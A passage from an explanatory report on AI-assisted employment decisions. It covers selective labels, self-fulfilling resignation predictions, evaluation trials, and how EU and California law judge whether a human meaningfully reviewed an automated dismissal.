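But in the example, 40 honest employees get their jobs back, whatever anyone thinks of the process. The objection applies to an appeal that rarely changes a wrong decision. A firm can find out whether it has this kind of appeal by investigating a random sample of the dismissals that nobody appealed. In the example, 38 of these 101 dismissals were wrongful, so even a modest sample would show that many honest people had not appealed.

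A more serious worry is that appeals might make the firm less careful before dismissing people. A supervisor may confirm a doubtful flag more readily if she thinks an innocent employee can always appeal. If the firm replaced its well-informed managers' reviews with appeals, wrongful dismissals would rise from 19 to 55, and another 40 people would have to prove their innocence while out of work. With both reviews and appeals, some of the 19 could get their jobs back.

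## Why a harmful use can leave the model looking accurate

A firm that regularly checks its HR model against its own records may find that accuracy is steady or even improving while managers use the model in ways that hurt people. This happens either because the firm never sees the outcomes that would prove the model wrong, or because managers' reactions make its predictions come true. The firm learns that a flag was wrong when an employee wins an appeal, but most wrong recommendations never show up in its records as errors.

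### Outcomes that nobody sees

Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 jobs and the firm hires the 100 its model recommends. A year later, 70 of them are doing well. Nobody knows how the other 900 would have done. The firm's records would look the same whether 30 of those 900 would have done well, in which case the model found 70% of the good applicants, or 300 would have, in which case it found only 19%.

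Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decision selects whose outcome (or "label") enters the data. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes encountering it while advising a company that made very small loans. If a loan officer approved a loan that the AI would have refused, the company could tell from the repayment record who was right, but if the officer refused a loan that the AI would have approved, there was no repayment record to check. A lender notices bad loans because it loses money on them, whereas a wrong refusal harms the applicant. An employer is in much the same position, since it can see how a bad hire performs but not how a wrongly rejected applicant would have performed.

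Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024) point out in *Hiring as Exploration* that developers commonly fill this gap by training the model as if everyone the firm did not interview would have failed. This completely hides the model's wrongful rejections. Suppose 130 of the 900 rejected applicants would have done well, and the model is right about 840 of the 1,000 applicants, or 84%. If the firm counts every rejected applicant as a failure, the model's measured accuracy is 97%, and it would still be 97% if the model had wrongly rejected 300 people instead of 130. A new model trained on these records would learn to reject the same kinds of people.

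### Why overrides do not fill the gap

When managers override the model and hire applicants it rejected, the company learns how some of those applicants perform. Suppose 14% of all rejected applicants would do well, but managers hire 20 of them and 12 do well. The 60% success rate among these hires is much higher than the rate for all rejected applicants, presumably because the managers chose people who had impressed them in some way, such as with a portfolio. If they had hired their friends instead, fewer than 14% might have done well.

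Statisticians can correct for the managers' choices if the records contain everything that influenced those choices, but not if a manager relied on an unrecorded fact that also affects how well people work. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes outcomes in such data as "missing not at random". With these data, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) can give only a range for some measures of an algorithm's performance. To get a single figure, it has to assume that the recorded facts account for whose outcomes are missing.

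The usual corrections also require every applicant to have had some chance of being hired, according to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018). If managers never hire anyone without a degree, the firm has no outcome data for such applicants, so the model can only extrapolate from graduates.

Inconsistent managers are more useful here than consistent ones. In *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, Cowgill (2020) argues that a recruiter whose choices vary with her mood occasionally picks someone she would normally reject, which gives the firm an outcome it would otherwise lack. He tested an algorithm trained on a large company's past hiring of software engineers. The algorithm's advantage over recruiters was greatest for candidates they had rarely chosen but had judged inconsistently.

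This accidental source of information may disappear once the model is in use. Cowgill also found that recruiters who saw the algorithm's judgement deferred to it. If all recruiters do that, the next version of the model will have fewer unexpected outcomes to learn from.

### Predictions that managers make come true

A firm eventually sees whether an employee resigns, so missing outcomes are less of a problem for a model that predicts resignations. But managers may change the outcome by acting on the prediction.

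Suppose a model flags 200 of a firm's 1,000 employees as likely to resign within a year. If nobody acted on the flags, 60% of those employees would leave, compared with 10% of the other 800. Now suppose managers stop training and promoting the flagged employees because they think it would be wasted on people about to leave. The flagged employees notice that their careers have stalled, and 80% of them leave. In another firm with the same model and workforce, managers offer flagged employees a raise, and only 30% leave.

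| | Nobody acts on the flags | Managers stop training and promoting | Managers offer a raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged employees who leave | 120 (60%) | 160 (80%) | 60 (30%) |
| Other employees who leave | 80 (10%) | 80 (10%) | 80 (10%) |
| Measured accuracy | 84% | 88% | 78% |
| AUC | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.63 |

The AUC, or area under the curve, is a common measure of how well a model separates two groups. Here it is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen leaver a higher risk score than a randomly chosen stayer, counting ties as half.

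Both measures improve when managers harm the flagged employees. Of the 200 flags, 80 would have been wrong if nobody had acted on them, but managers drove out 40 of those 80 employees, which made the predictions correct. The raise persuaded 60 people to stay, and each of them now counts as an error. A firm that judged the two policies by the model's accuracy would keep the harmful one and might well scrap the model that was helping it retain staff.

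The numbers are invented, and real managers might have a much smaller effect. Some of the people who left may also have found better jobs. But neglect that drives out any flagged employees will inflate the measured accuracy, however small the effect.

### The proof from medicine

Doctors use predictions in a similar way when they decide whom to treat. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) imagine a hospital that gives radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital decides to reserve it for those with the longest expected survival. Its model predicts survival from tumour growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so they lose the treatment. But these tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn it from the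 patients it was helping. Those patients now die even sooner, which makes the model better at telling the two groups apart.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove when a harmful use can leave a model looking accurate in a simple setting. The model divides patients into two groups, and the mix of patients is the same before and after its introduction. The hospital used to treat everyone or no one, and now it treats only one group. One group's treatment therefore stays the same, and so do its outcomes. The AUC rises if the other group's outcomes move further from that group's and falls if they move closer.

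Whether a rise in AUC is good or bad depends on the firm's earlier policy. The neglectful firm used to train everyone and now trains only unflagged employees. Flagged employees became more likely to leave, which raised the AUC. If the firm had previously trained nobody, the same rule could have raised the AUC by making unflagged employees more likely to stay, which would be a benefit. The conditions for harm do not include the model's accuracy before its introduction, so even an excellent record does not guarantee that using the model will be harmless. In numerical experiments, harmful policies sometimes raised the AUC by more than 0.1 without unusually strong treatment effects.

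Their other main result concerns calibration. A model is calibrated for a group if its predicted chances match what happens, such as when 60% of the people with a predicted 60% risk of leaving do leave. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can be calibrated both before and after it changes the treatment policy only if, for each group, the treatment stayed the same or made no difference to the predicted outcome. They conclude that a model that stays calibrated is useless for deciding on treatment.

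The resignation example illustrates the proof. If the model predicts a 60% risk for flagged employees and 60% still leave after managers have acted on the prediction, the managers have not changed how many leave. The neglect would increase that share to 80% and the raise would reduce it to 30%, so either would break the model's calibration.

However, "useless" applies only to the outcome that the model predicts. An employee may miss a promotion because of a flag and stay anyway. If missing a promotion didn't change whether any flagged employee resigned, the model would remain perfectly calibrated on resignations while 200 people lost chances to advance. Personnel decisions also rarely fit the assumption that a firm once treated everyone alike. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend using changes in AUC only to work out afterwards whether an untested model did harm, not as a routine test of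 new models.

### Performative prediction and retraining

Predictions that influence what they predict are called performative. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) developed a mathematical framework for them in *Performative Prediction*. In one of their examples, a bank charges a higher interest rate to borrowers it predicts are risky, which makes them more likely to default.

Let θ stand for the model's settings and *Z* for a person's recorded facts and outcome. *D*(θ) is the distribution of *Z* once the firm uses the model with those settings, and ℓ(*Z*; θ) is the size of the model's error. The performative risk is the average error on the outcomes that the model itself helps to produce:

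PR(θ) = E<sub>*Z*∼*D*(θ)</sub>[ℓ(*Z*; θ)].

The settings appear twice because they affect both the predictions and the outcomes. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk. It is performatively stable if retraining it on the outcomes it produced gives the same model.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, and their formula can also describe resignations. Suppose 70% of high-risk employees and 30% of low-risk employees would leave if predictions had no effect. For every ten percentage points by which a high-risk employee's predicted risk exceeds 50%, managers' neglect raises the chance of leaving by two points. For every ten points by which a low-risk employee's predicted risk falls below 50%, the chance of leaving drops by two points. The table gives the results for high-risk employees, with the model's error measured as the squared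 difference between its prediction and the outcome.

| Model | Predicted risk | Actually leave | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its own effect | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Performatively stable | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Performatively optimal | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

A firm that notices the gap between 70% and 74% will probably retrain its model. The new one predicts 74%, and 74.8% leave. After a few more rounds, the predicted and actual rates are both 75%. Retraining has made the model perfectly calibrated and closed the gap that was the only sign of a problem, but five more of every hundred high-risk employees leave than if managers had ignored the predictions.

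The optimal model is worse for these employees. It exaggerates their risk of resigning because doing so leads more of them to resign and makes resignations easier to predict. Performative risk measures only prediction error, so a model can minimise it by changing what people do.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles at a stable point if the error function is well behaved and outcomes are not too sensitive to changes in the model. A stable point can be bad even for prediction. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining leads to the highest possible performative risk, and *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a model can have the highest risk while being calibrated on the outcomes it shapes.

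### Comparing people near the cut-off

To detect this kind of harm, a firm needs to know what would have happened to the same people under a different recommendation. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) studies cases in which the prediction itself affects a person's outcome, regardless of how the model arrived at it. The resignation flag is such a case because managers react to the flag, not the calculation behind it. The firm should therefore compare employees who are alike except for the flag.

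A company can estimate the flag's effect by comparing employees just above and just below the cut-off. If the model flags everyone with a score above 0.6, an employee who scores 0.61 is much like one who scores 0.59. Suppose 50% of those just below the cut-off leave and 68% of those just above it do. The difference in scores might explain a point or two of this gap, but the flag probably caused most of it. The comparison needs many employees near the cut-off and gives little information about those far from it. It also fails if managers can see the scores and treat 0.59 as a warning too.

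The comparison has a further problem in hiring, because applicants just below the cut-off never start work. A firm could look up their later careers, as Avery and colleagues did with LinkedIn, or use chance differences in who gets an interview. The US company that Li and colleagues studied assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and a recruiter at the 75th percentile of leniency granted interviews at a rate 50% higher than one at the 25th. The researchers could therefore study applicants who got an interview only because a lenient recruiter read their résumé. Among them, those a model rated highly were more likely to be hired, so the company would probably have done better to follow the model in borderline cases.

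### Hiring against the recommendation

The firm can find wrong rejections more directly by hiring a few rejected applicants at random. In the example with 900 rejections, a random 20 would include about three who do well. But three successes in 20 are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 38%, so the firm would learn little from one small round. Interviewing rejected applicants at random is cheaper and allows a larger sample, although an interview reveals less than a year of work does.

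Li and colleagues tested a more targeted approach on 88,666 applications for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science at a Fortune 500 company. They compared the company's recruiters with two models that chose whom to interview. The conventional model picked the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The exploration model added a bonus for applicants whose records were unlike those in its training data, so it selected more people whose predictions were less certain.

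| | Recruiters | Conventional model | Exploration model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic share of those chosen for interview | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Share of those chosen who would be hired (estimated for the models) | 10% | 32% | 27% |

Both models look far better than the recruiters on hiring rate, and a company that checked only that measure would prefer the conventional model. It would interview less than half as many Black and Hispanic applicants as before, and would rarely find out whether it had been wrong to reject the others. The exploration model had a slightly lower estimated hiring rate but chose almost six times as many of these applicants as the conventional model. When the researchers removed race, ethnicity and gender from the exploration model's data, Black and Hispanic applicants' share of those it chose fell to 14%, still above the recruiters' figure.

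The company never used either model. Li and colleagues applied them to old records, which contain outcomes only for people the recruiters had interviewed. If the exploration model chose 50 theatre graduates and recruiters had interviewed five of them, the researchers could update the model with only those five. They had to infer the others' hiring rates from similar applicants who had been interviewed. Those estimates would be misleading if recruiters had screened out weak candidates for reasons missing from the data. The researchers found no sign of this, since applicants picked by strict recruiters were no more likely to be hired than those picked by lenient ones.

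Being hired is also an imperfect measure of quality, because it depends on the judgement of the company's own interviewers. Only 296 people in the training data had performance ratings. Neither model visibly learned much during the 16-month test, so the case for exploration in the long run rests on simulations. When the researchers simulated a steady improvement in Black applicants' prospects, the exploration model detected it much sooner than the conventional model, which hardly ever chose these applicants.

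### Keeping a record of what managers did

Most firms could start by keeping better records, which requires no experiment. A log of overrides should contain the recommendation, the decision, the manager's reason and what happened to the person later.

The log should also record what managers do when they accept the model's prediction. In the resignation example, the firm would need to know which flagged employees lost training or received a raise. Without that information, it can't distinguish an employee who would have left anyway from one who left because of how managers responded to the flag. Even with it, the log can't show what a manager would have done without the model.

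### Testing the whole arrangement

Comparing resignations before and after a firm introduces a model is also unreliable, because the job market may have changed too. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster trial, in which only a randomly chosen group of doctors has access to the model. A firm could give resignation flags to the managers of 40 randomly chosen departments and withhold them in 40 others, then compare resignations, training and promotions across all their staff. Randomising by department matters because a manager who sees flags for only half her team may give the other half the training she withholds from flagged employees.

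A randomised trial can measure a change in wrong rejections even though nobody observes how the rejected applicants would have performed. D'Amour explains a method for this by Ben-Michael and colleagues. Suppose recruiters without the model and recruiters with it each receive 1,000 applicants at random and hire 100. Both groups contain about the same number of applicants who would do well. If 60 of the hires do well without the model and 70 do well with it, the recruiters with the model must have wrongly rejected about ten fewer people. The firm can work this out without knowing how many good applicants were in either group.

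The same trial can't show exactly how well the model would perform if it decided alone. The model might choose applicants whom both groups of recruiters would have rejected, and those applicants' outcomes would be missing. Ben-Michael and colleagues can therefore calculate only a range for its performance.

Their method also assumes that people's outcomes depend on whether they are hired but not on how the firm decided. That would be false if supervisors gave better projects to recruits with high scores, which would be another self-fulfilling prediction. Supervisors should therefore not know which recruits the model recommended. Cowgill took a similar precaution in an experiment where the algorithm overrode recruiters' interview decisions at random, by not telling interviewers how a candidate had been selected. Candidates chosen only by the algorithm were 14% more likely to pass and receive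 an offer than those chosen by both the algorithm and the recruiters.

Trials can also measure effects on groups. In another recruitment experiment, Avery, who also worked on the Monash study, found that showing evaluators the applicants' AI scores closed a gender gap in their assessments that otherwise disadvantaged women.

### Is it fair to assign people at random?

Cowgill notes that people sometimes regard algorithms that randomise deliberately as taboo or unethical. Their unease is understandable, because someone who loses a job to a randomly chosen applicant with a lower score has a real grievance, even though the firm's next model will be better. Employees in a trial may also not know they are in one.

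The usual reply is that chance already plays a large part in these decisions. At the company Li and colleagues studied, an applicant's prospects depended on which recruiter happened to open her file, and the company learned nothing from this variation. A firm that introduces an untested model everywhere is also experimenting on its staff, but it involves more people than a trial would and has no comparison group.

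This reply is convincing only while the firm doesn't know which option is better for the people involved. Once the firm has good evidence that neglect drives flagged employees out, it can't justify assigning more people to be neglected. It also couldn't justify dismissing employees at random, since it would know that most of them had done nothing wrong.

Few useful trials require anything like that. A firm can randomise which managers see the flags, or create ten extra interview places and fill them by lottery from the rejected applicants, so that nobody loses a place. It should also tell employees or their union that it is running a trial. Some managers may behave better because they know about it, which would make the harm look smaller than it is.

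## How the law decides whether a human made the decision

An employer that ran such a trial would know how far the recommendations had changed its managers' decisions. Courts rarely have that evidence. They usually have a signature and perhaps a log of how long someone had the file open, and they apply a legal test that lawmakers wrote for many kinds of software. The European Union and California distinguish advice from decisions differently, so a manager's signature may satisfy one law but not another.

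### "Solely" automated

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects on them or affects them to a similar degree. Dismissal clearly has such an effect, and the regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example.

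An employer may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Regulators doubt that employees, who depend on their employer, can consent freely. It is also hard to see why a firm would need to dismiss people without a person reviewing their cases. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening the contract exception so that a firm could use it even where a person could have made the decision.

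Most disputes are about the word "solely". The EU's data protection authorities rejected a literal reading in their 2018 guidelines, under which a firm cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". A literal reading would let the firm in the time-record example avoid the article by paying a clerk to press a key 185 times. Under the guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all relevant data. The guidelines do not bind courts, but judges have used similar reasoning.

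The easiest case is an employer whose software rejects 950 of 1,000 applicants before a recruiter opens a file. Even if a person decided to shortlist 50, that person chose only a number and made no decision about any of the 950 rejected applicants.

### When the score is already the decision

In the *SCHUFA* case (C-634/21), the EU's Court of Justice considered whether the decision was made at an earlier stage, when a loan applicant's credit score was calculated. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells lenders scores for how likely people are to repay. After a lender turned down a loan applicant, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy, and said that the lenders made the decisions.

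In December 2023 the court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that had referred the case, a low score almost always led to a refusal. The judges worried that if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender could not because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

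The same reasoning could apply to a company that sells scores for job applicants. If employers nearly always follow the scores, the vendor may be making automated decisions about applicants and may have to explain those decisions. An applicant would not need to show that any recruiter was careless.

However, the court did not define "draws strongly". If frequent agreement is enough, the test would cover experts who check an excellent model thoroughly and rarely find a mistake. "Draws" suggests that the score must influence the outcome, but the evidence before the court was about how often low scores and refusals occurred together.

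It is also uncertain how the ruling applies to a firm that builds its own model. Such a firm both holds the model and makes the decision, so there is less of a gap in legal protection to close. But the court interpreted "decision" broadly, and it would be odd if an employer could avoid the ruling by bringing the software in-house.

In a later case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), the court held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how a firm used their data in an automated decision, and that a complicated formula is not enough. If a court first accepted that a dismissal was automated, the employee could therefore expect to learn which time entries led to the flag.

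### The Uber and Ola rulings

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal judged a human review directly in April 2023. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts over alleged fraud. The company said a specialist team in Kraków investigated the software's fraud signals, and that two members had to agree before a deactivation. A lower court had accepted in 2021 that people made these decisions.

The appeal judges found that the human involvement was not "much more than a purely symbolic act", because Uber had not shown what the team members knew or how they were qualified, and nobody had spoken to the drivers. Requiring a second signature did not help Uber's case, presumably because a second person who saw only the software's signal would add no information.

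The judges expected Uber to prove that its review was real. This matters because drivers cannot know what happened in Kraków, just as the Meta plaintiffs cannot know how they ended up on the layoff list. The ruling required Uber to explain the decisions, and a court later ordered it to pay €584,000 for failing to comply fully.

In a parallel case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, the same court ordered Ola to explain how it used a fraud probability score and an earnings profile. These cases are better evidence about drivers' right to information than about their right to keep working, but they show that a company can lose if it provides no information about its reviewers.

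### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) will soon impose stricter rules on platforms. Its provisions on automated systems cover decisions that software makes or supports, so a platform cannot avoid them by calling its software advisory.

Article 10 requires a human to make any decision to suspend or end a worker's account. Platforms must employ enough overseers with the competence, training and authority to override the system, and must protect them from dismissal or discipline for overriding it. At least every two years, platforms must also evaluate how the system's decisions affect workers, with workers' representatives taking part.

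Article 11 entitles workers to an explanation, and to written reasons no later than the day a suspension or termination takes effect. If a worker asks for a review, the platform must give a reasoned reply within two weeks. The median driver in the Seattle study got back on the app after 111 days, so this deadline could make a large difference if platforms keep to it. However, a worker who receives a reply may still not be reinstated, and the directive does not require the reviewer to be independent of the company.

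The directive also does not say how much a human must do to "take" a decision. An employee who confirms every suspension would satisfy the wording of Article 10, but probably not its purpose. Judges may well borrow the Amsterdam court's reasoning when they rule on the new national laws.

Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia had those laws in place by the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to an EUobserver survey reported in 444.hu's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of the directive. Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status, but that status alone does not give them a human review.

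Days earlier, Human Rights Watch's *EU: Act Now on Gig Worker Protections* (2026) had counted three member states, not including Lithuania, and eight, including Germany, that had not published a draft. Eurofound (2026), the EU's agency for research on working conditions, reports that in September the Bundesrat, which represents the German states, had asked the federal government for a bill. Spain published a draft in the summer.

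In Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026), Silvia Rainone of the European Trade Union Institute says the delays in implementing the law to protect platform workers are not especially dramatic in countries with elections. She worries more that some governments, particularly the Czech one, will use the new law to weaken existing protections.

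Until a courier's country writes the directive into its own law, she generally cannot sue a private platform under it, although judges must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can. She can still rely on Article 22 of the GDPR, which applies directly everywhere in the EU.

### The AI Act's overseers

The employer in the time-record example is not a platform, so the directive would not apply to it. The EU's AI Act would apply if the employer's model counts as an AI system. The act classes AI used for recruiting, promoting, dismissing and monitoring workers as high-risk. The duties for these systems start on 2 December 2027, after a postponement in 2026.

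Some preparatory tools are exempt from the high-risk category if they do not materially influence a decision. But this exemption never applies to a system that profiles people by evaluating personal characteristics such as their behaviour or performance at work. A model that estimates who falsified time records almost certainly profiles people, so it would be high-risk even if managers treated its flags only as advice.

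Article 14 requires the supplier to design the system so that overseers can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the employer to give oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them.

These duties do not depend on who made the decision. An employer could break Article 26 by assigning an untrained supervisor to review the flags, even if she decided every case correctly. An employer that complies could still dismiss innocent people, because the act does not require overseers to catch any particular share of errors. Knowing about automation bias also would not give a supervisor the facts she lacks.

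### California's "primarily relies"

California's No Robo Bosses Act, SB 947, takes effect on 1 July 2027. Its final text, printed in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), covers software that produces a score, classification or recommendation to "assist or replace" human judgement. The Act therefore applies to advisory tools, but an employer's duties depend on how heavily the employer relies on them.

An employer may not rely solely on such a system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that "primarily relies" on the output must have a person corroborate the decision. If that person cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision. An employer that relies on the output to a lesser degree has no duty to corroborate.

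The act does not define "primarily relies", and National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* predicts that employers and enforcers will litigate its meaning. The phrase might mean that the flag carried more weight than all the other evidence, or that the firm would not have dismissed the employee without the flag. Suppose an investigator spends a month on a flagged case and obtains a confession. By the time of the dismissal, the flag carries hardly any weight, but the firm would never have looked at the employee without it. The first reading seems more sensible, since the second would cover almost every case that began with a flag.

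### What counts as corroboration

The reviewer may corroborate the decision with other evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews, or with the data "used to produce" the output. Relying on that data could undo much of the protection. For example, a model might flag an employee whose time sheet shows eight hours when the clock shows none. A supervisor who checks the same two records will confirm the discrepancy but won't learn whether the employee falsified his hours or spent the day with a client.

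National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives an example in which corroboration works. Software reviews timecards and flags an employee for chronic absenteeism, but a reviewer checks his file and finds that he is on protected leave, so the firm can't use the flag. The reviewer found the mistake only because she looked beyond the timecards, which the act allows but does not clearly require.

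In the time-record example, the standard for corroboration could greatly change how many honest employees the firm dismisses. If a second look at the model's own data is enough, the supervisor can confirm all 185 flags in an afternoon, and the firm dismisses 95 honest employees. If corroboration requires independent evidence, she gets through 60 files, and the firm may not use the other 125 flags. Assuming she overturns 80% of the wrong flags and 10% of the right ones, as the well-informed managers did, the firm dismisses about 32 people, of whom six are honest.

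Under the stricter reading, the firm dismisses only 26 falsifiers instead of 90, though it could catch more by paying for more review time. The most useful feature of SB 947 is probably that an unread file can no longer lead to a dismissal by default, so a rushed review harms the firm rather than the employee.

### Notice, proof and penalties

An employer that primarily relied on a system must give the employee a separate written notice when it tells her the decision. The notice must state that the employer relied on the system and that a person corroborated the output. It must also name a human contact and mention the ban on retaliation. She can then ask for a "meaningful, objective description" of her data that the system used. Because the notice arrives with the decision, it helps her challenge a dismissal but not prevent it.

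The act does not set up an appeal either, so nothing in it obliges anyone to reconsider if she then sends in new evidence.

The act makes proof easier than it was for the Meta plaintiffs. Once someone shows that an employer used a system to make a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. But dismissed employees may struggle to show that a system was used, because an employer that denies relying primarily on it will not send a notice. They also cannot bring an ordinary lawsuit under the act. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce it, although National Law Review expects some employees to try another California law that lets workers sue over labour code violations on the state's behalf.

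The civil penalty is $500 per violation, less than a full-time worker earns in a week at California's minimum wage. If each of the 185 dismissals counted as one violation, the firm would owe $92,500. That alone may not change a large company's behaviour. Prosecutors can also seek injunctions, punitive damages and legal fees, which would deter it more.

### What the 2025 bill would have covered

Governor Newsom vetoed an earlier version, SB 7, in October 2025. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, it already contained the ban on sole reliance and the duty to have a human reviewer. Newsom objected to the bill's breadth, complaining in his veto message of "unfocused notification requirements" on firms using "even the most innocuous tools" (quoted by National Law Review).

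| | SB 7 (vetoed) | SB 947 (enacted) |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Most employment decisions, including hiring and promotion | Discipline and dismissal |
| People | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
| Notice | Mostly before use | After the decision |
| Access to data | The last 12 months of the worker's data | A description of the employee's data |

Legislators cut SB 947 further during 2026. Early versions let workers sue for damages and covered the deactivation of app accounts, according to the successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026). The bill's sponsor had also wanted to stop employers from using workers' personal information to predict their behaviour, according to Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *McNerney Introduces No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight*. The final act has no such general ban, so an employer may still predict who will resign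 and leave those people off the promotion list without telling them.

The narrower scope also excludes the 950 unread job applications, the clearest example of fully automated decisions. A union can waive the act in a collective agreement, provided the agreement expressly covers pay and conditions and protects workers from algorithmic management.

### The state's privacy rules

Those applicants may get some help from California's privacy regulations, which cover hiring, promotion and dismissal. From 1 January 2027, larger businesses that use automated technology for these decisions must assess the risks and tell people beforehand. They must also explain a decision on request and let people opt out, though in some cases an exception applies, such as when the business offers an appeal to a human reviewer.

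The regulations apply only if the technology replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making, meaning that the business decides without human involvement. According to Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, Cybersecurity Audits* (2025), human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

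The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Draft Text of Regulations* (2024) was much broader than the final rules. It would have applied whenever a score was a "key factor" in a person's decision, which is close to the Court of Justice's test in *SCHUFA*. After businesses objected, the agency limited the rules to decisions made without human involvement. The agency explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* that it wanted to focus on higher-risk uses and make compliance simpler, and that it may revisit the definition.

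The change gives employers a reason to involve people in decisions, since a firm with competent reviewers does not have to provide the notices and opt-outs. It also gives employers a reason to exaggerate what their reviewers do. A firm can fall outside the privacy rules and still be covered by SB 947, because a manager may understand the output and read the file properly but still rely primarily on the flag.

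### A manager who signs every flag

Suppose the supervisor in the time-record example spends about 78 seconds on each of the 185 files, glances at the time sheet and signs every dismissal, although she has the formal right to refuse. For the table, also suppose that each law is in force and, for the directive, that the firm is a platform.

| Law | What the answer depends on | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
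| GDPR Article 22 | Whether her review was more than a token | Automated decision, probably |
| *SCHUFA* | Whether the dismissal draws strongly on the flag | Yes, if the ruling covers a firm's own model |
| Platform Work Directive | Whether a human being took the decision | Unclear |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Whether she had the competence, training, authority and support to oversee the model | Probably a breach, whoever decided |
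| SB 947 | How far the firm relied on the flag, and whether she corroborated it | Primary reliance, with corroboration in dispute |
| California privacy rules | Whether she understood the flag, analysed the relevant information and could change the decision | Unclear |

The firm's best argument under Article 22 is that she looked at each time sheet and could have refused to sign. The Amsterdam ruling suggests this argument would fail unless the firm could show what she knew and how she used it. However, a Dutch appeal court does not bind judges elsewhere in the EU, and the Court of Justice has not yet said how much a reviewer must do.

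Her understanding of the statistics could settle the question under the California privacy rules. If she mistakes the model's 95% accuracy for the chance that a flag is right, she does not know how to interpret the output, and the firm would fail the test even if she had plenty of time. If she knows the true chance is 48.6%, the remaining questions are whether glancing at a time sheet counts as analysis and whether "relevant" information includes facts she would have had to ask for.

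Overriding the model in a few cases could matter more to the firm than to its employees. If the supervisor cleared two people, the firm could tell a court that she had used her authority, but at least 93 honest employees would still lose their jobs.

### Does human oversight legitimise bad systems?

The legal scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 policies like these for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some prohibited purely automated decisions, some stressed that officials kept their discretion, and some required human involvement to be meaningful. Green argues that they all assume people can notice an algorithm's mistakes and correct them, and that the evidence does not support this assumption.

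If people cannot do this, Green argues, the rules are worse than useless. They make it easier to introduce a flawed algorithm, because the agency can answer critics by pointing to the official who has the last word. Both the agency and the vendor can then blame that official for any harm. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

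In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis objected that a Wisconsin judge had sentenced him after considering a risk score calculated by a secret method. The state's Supreme Court allowed the practice, with written warnings about the score's limits, partly because the score did not determine the sentence and the judge kept his discretion. The court did not require evidence that judges could tell when a score was wrong.

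Green was writing about governments and faulty algorithms. With an accurate HR model, oversight might instead legitimise a harsh rule for acting on the predictions. Article 22 would probably forbid the firm from dismissing all 185 flagged employees automatically. If a supervisor signs the 185 letters, the firm can at least argue that the article does not apply. The same 95 honest employees lose their jobs either way, but if a supervisor signs, they may also lose their right to contest the decision under Article 22.

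After the Uber ruling, a signature alone is a weak defence, and the AI Act requires competence and training. But these rules still rely on a competent, trained person to catch the errors. Participants in Sele and Chugunova's experiment had no incentive to approve the model's predictions without checking them, and they still could not tell which ones were far off.

The evidence is also more mixed than Green's argument requires. Child protection workers probably improved on a risk score, and the better bail judges made good use of facts the algorithm lacked. These results weaken the claim that people can't oversee algorithms, but they support his demand for evidence, because nobody could have predicted which group of professionals would succeed.

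A human decision-maker may also be valuable for reasons other than accuracy. She can listen to the employee, explain the decision and answer for it, and an employee may reasonably want that even if it doesn't change the result. A supervisor with 78 seconds per file offers none of these things, so this is a much stronger argument for having a supervisor talk with the employee than for merely requiring her signature.

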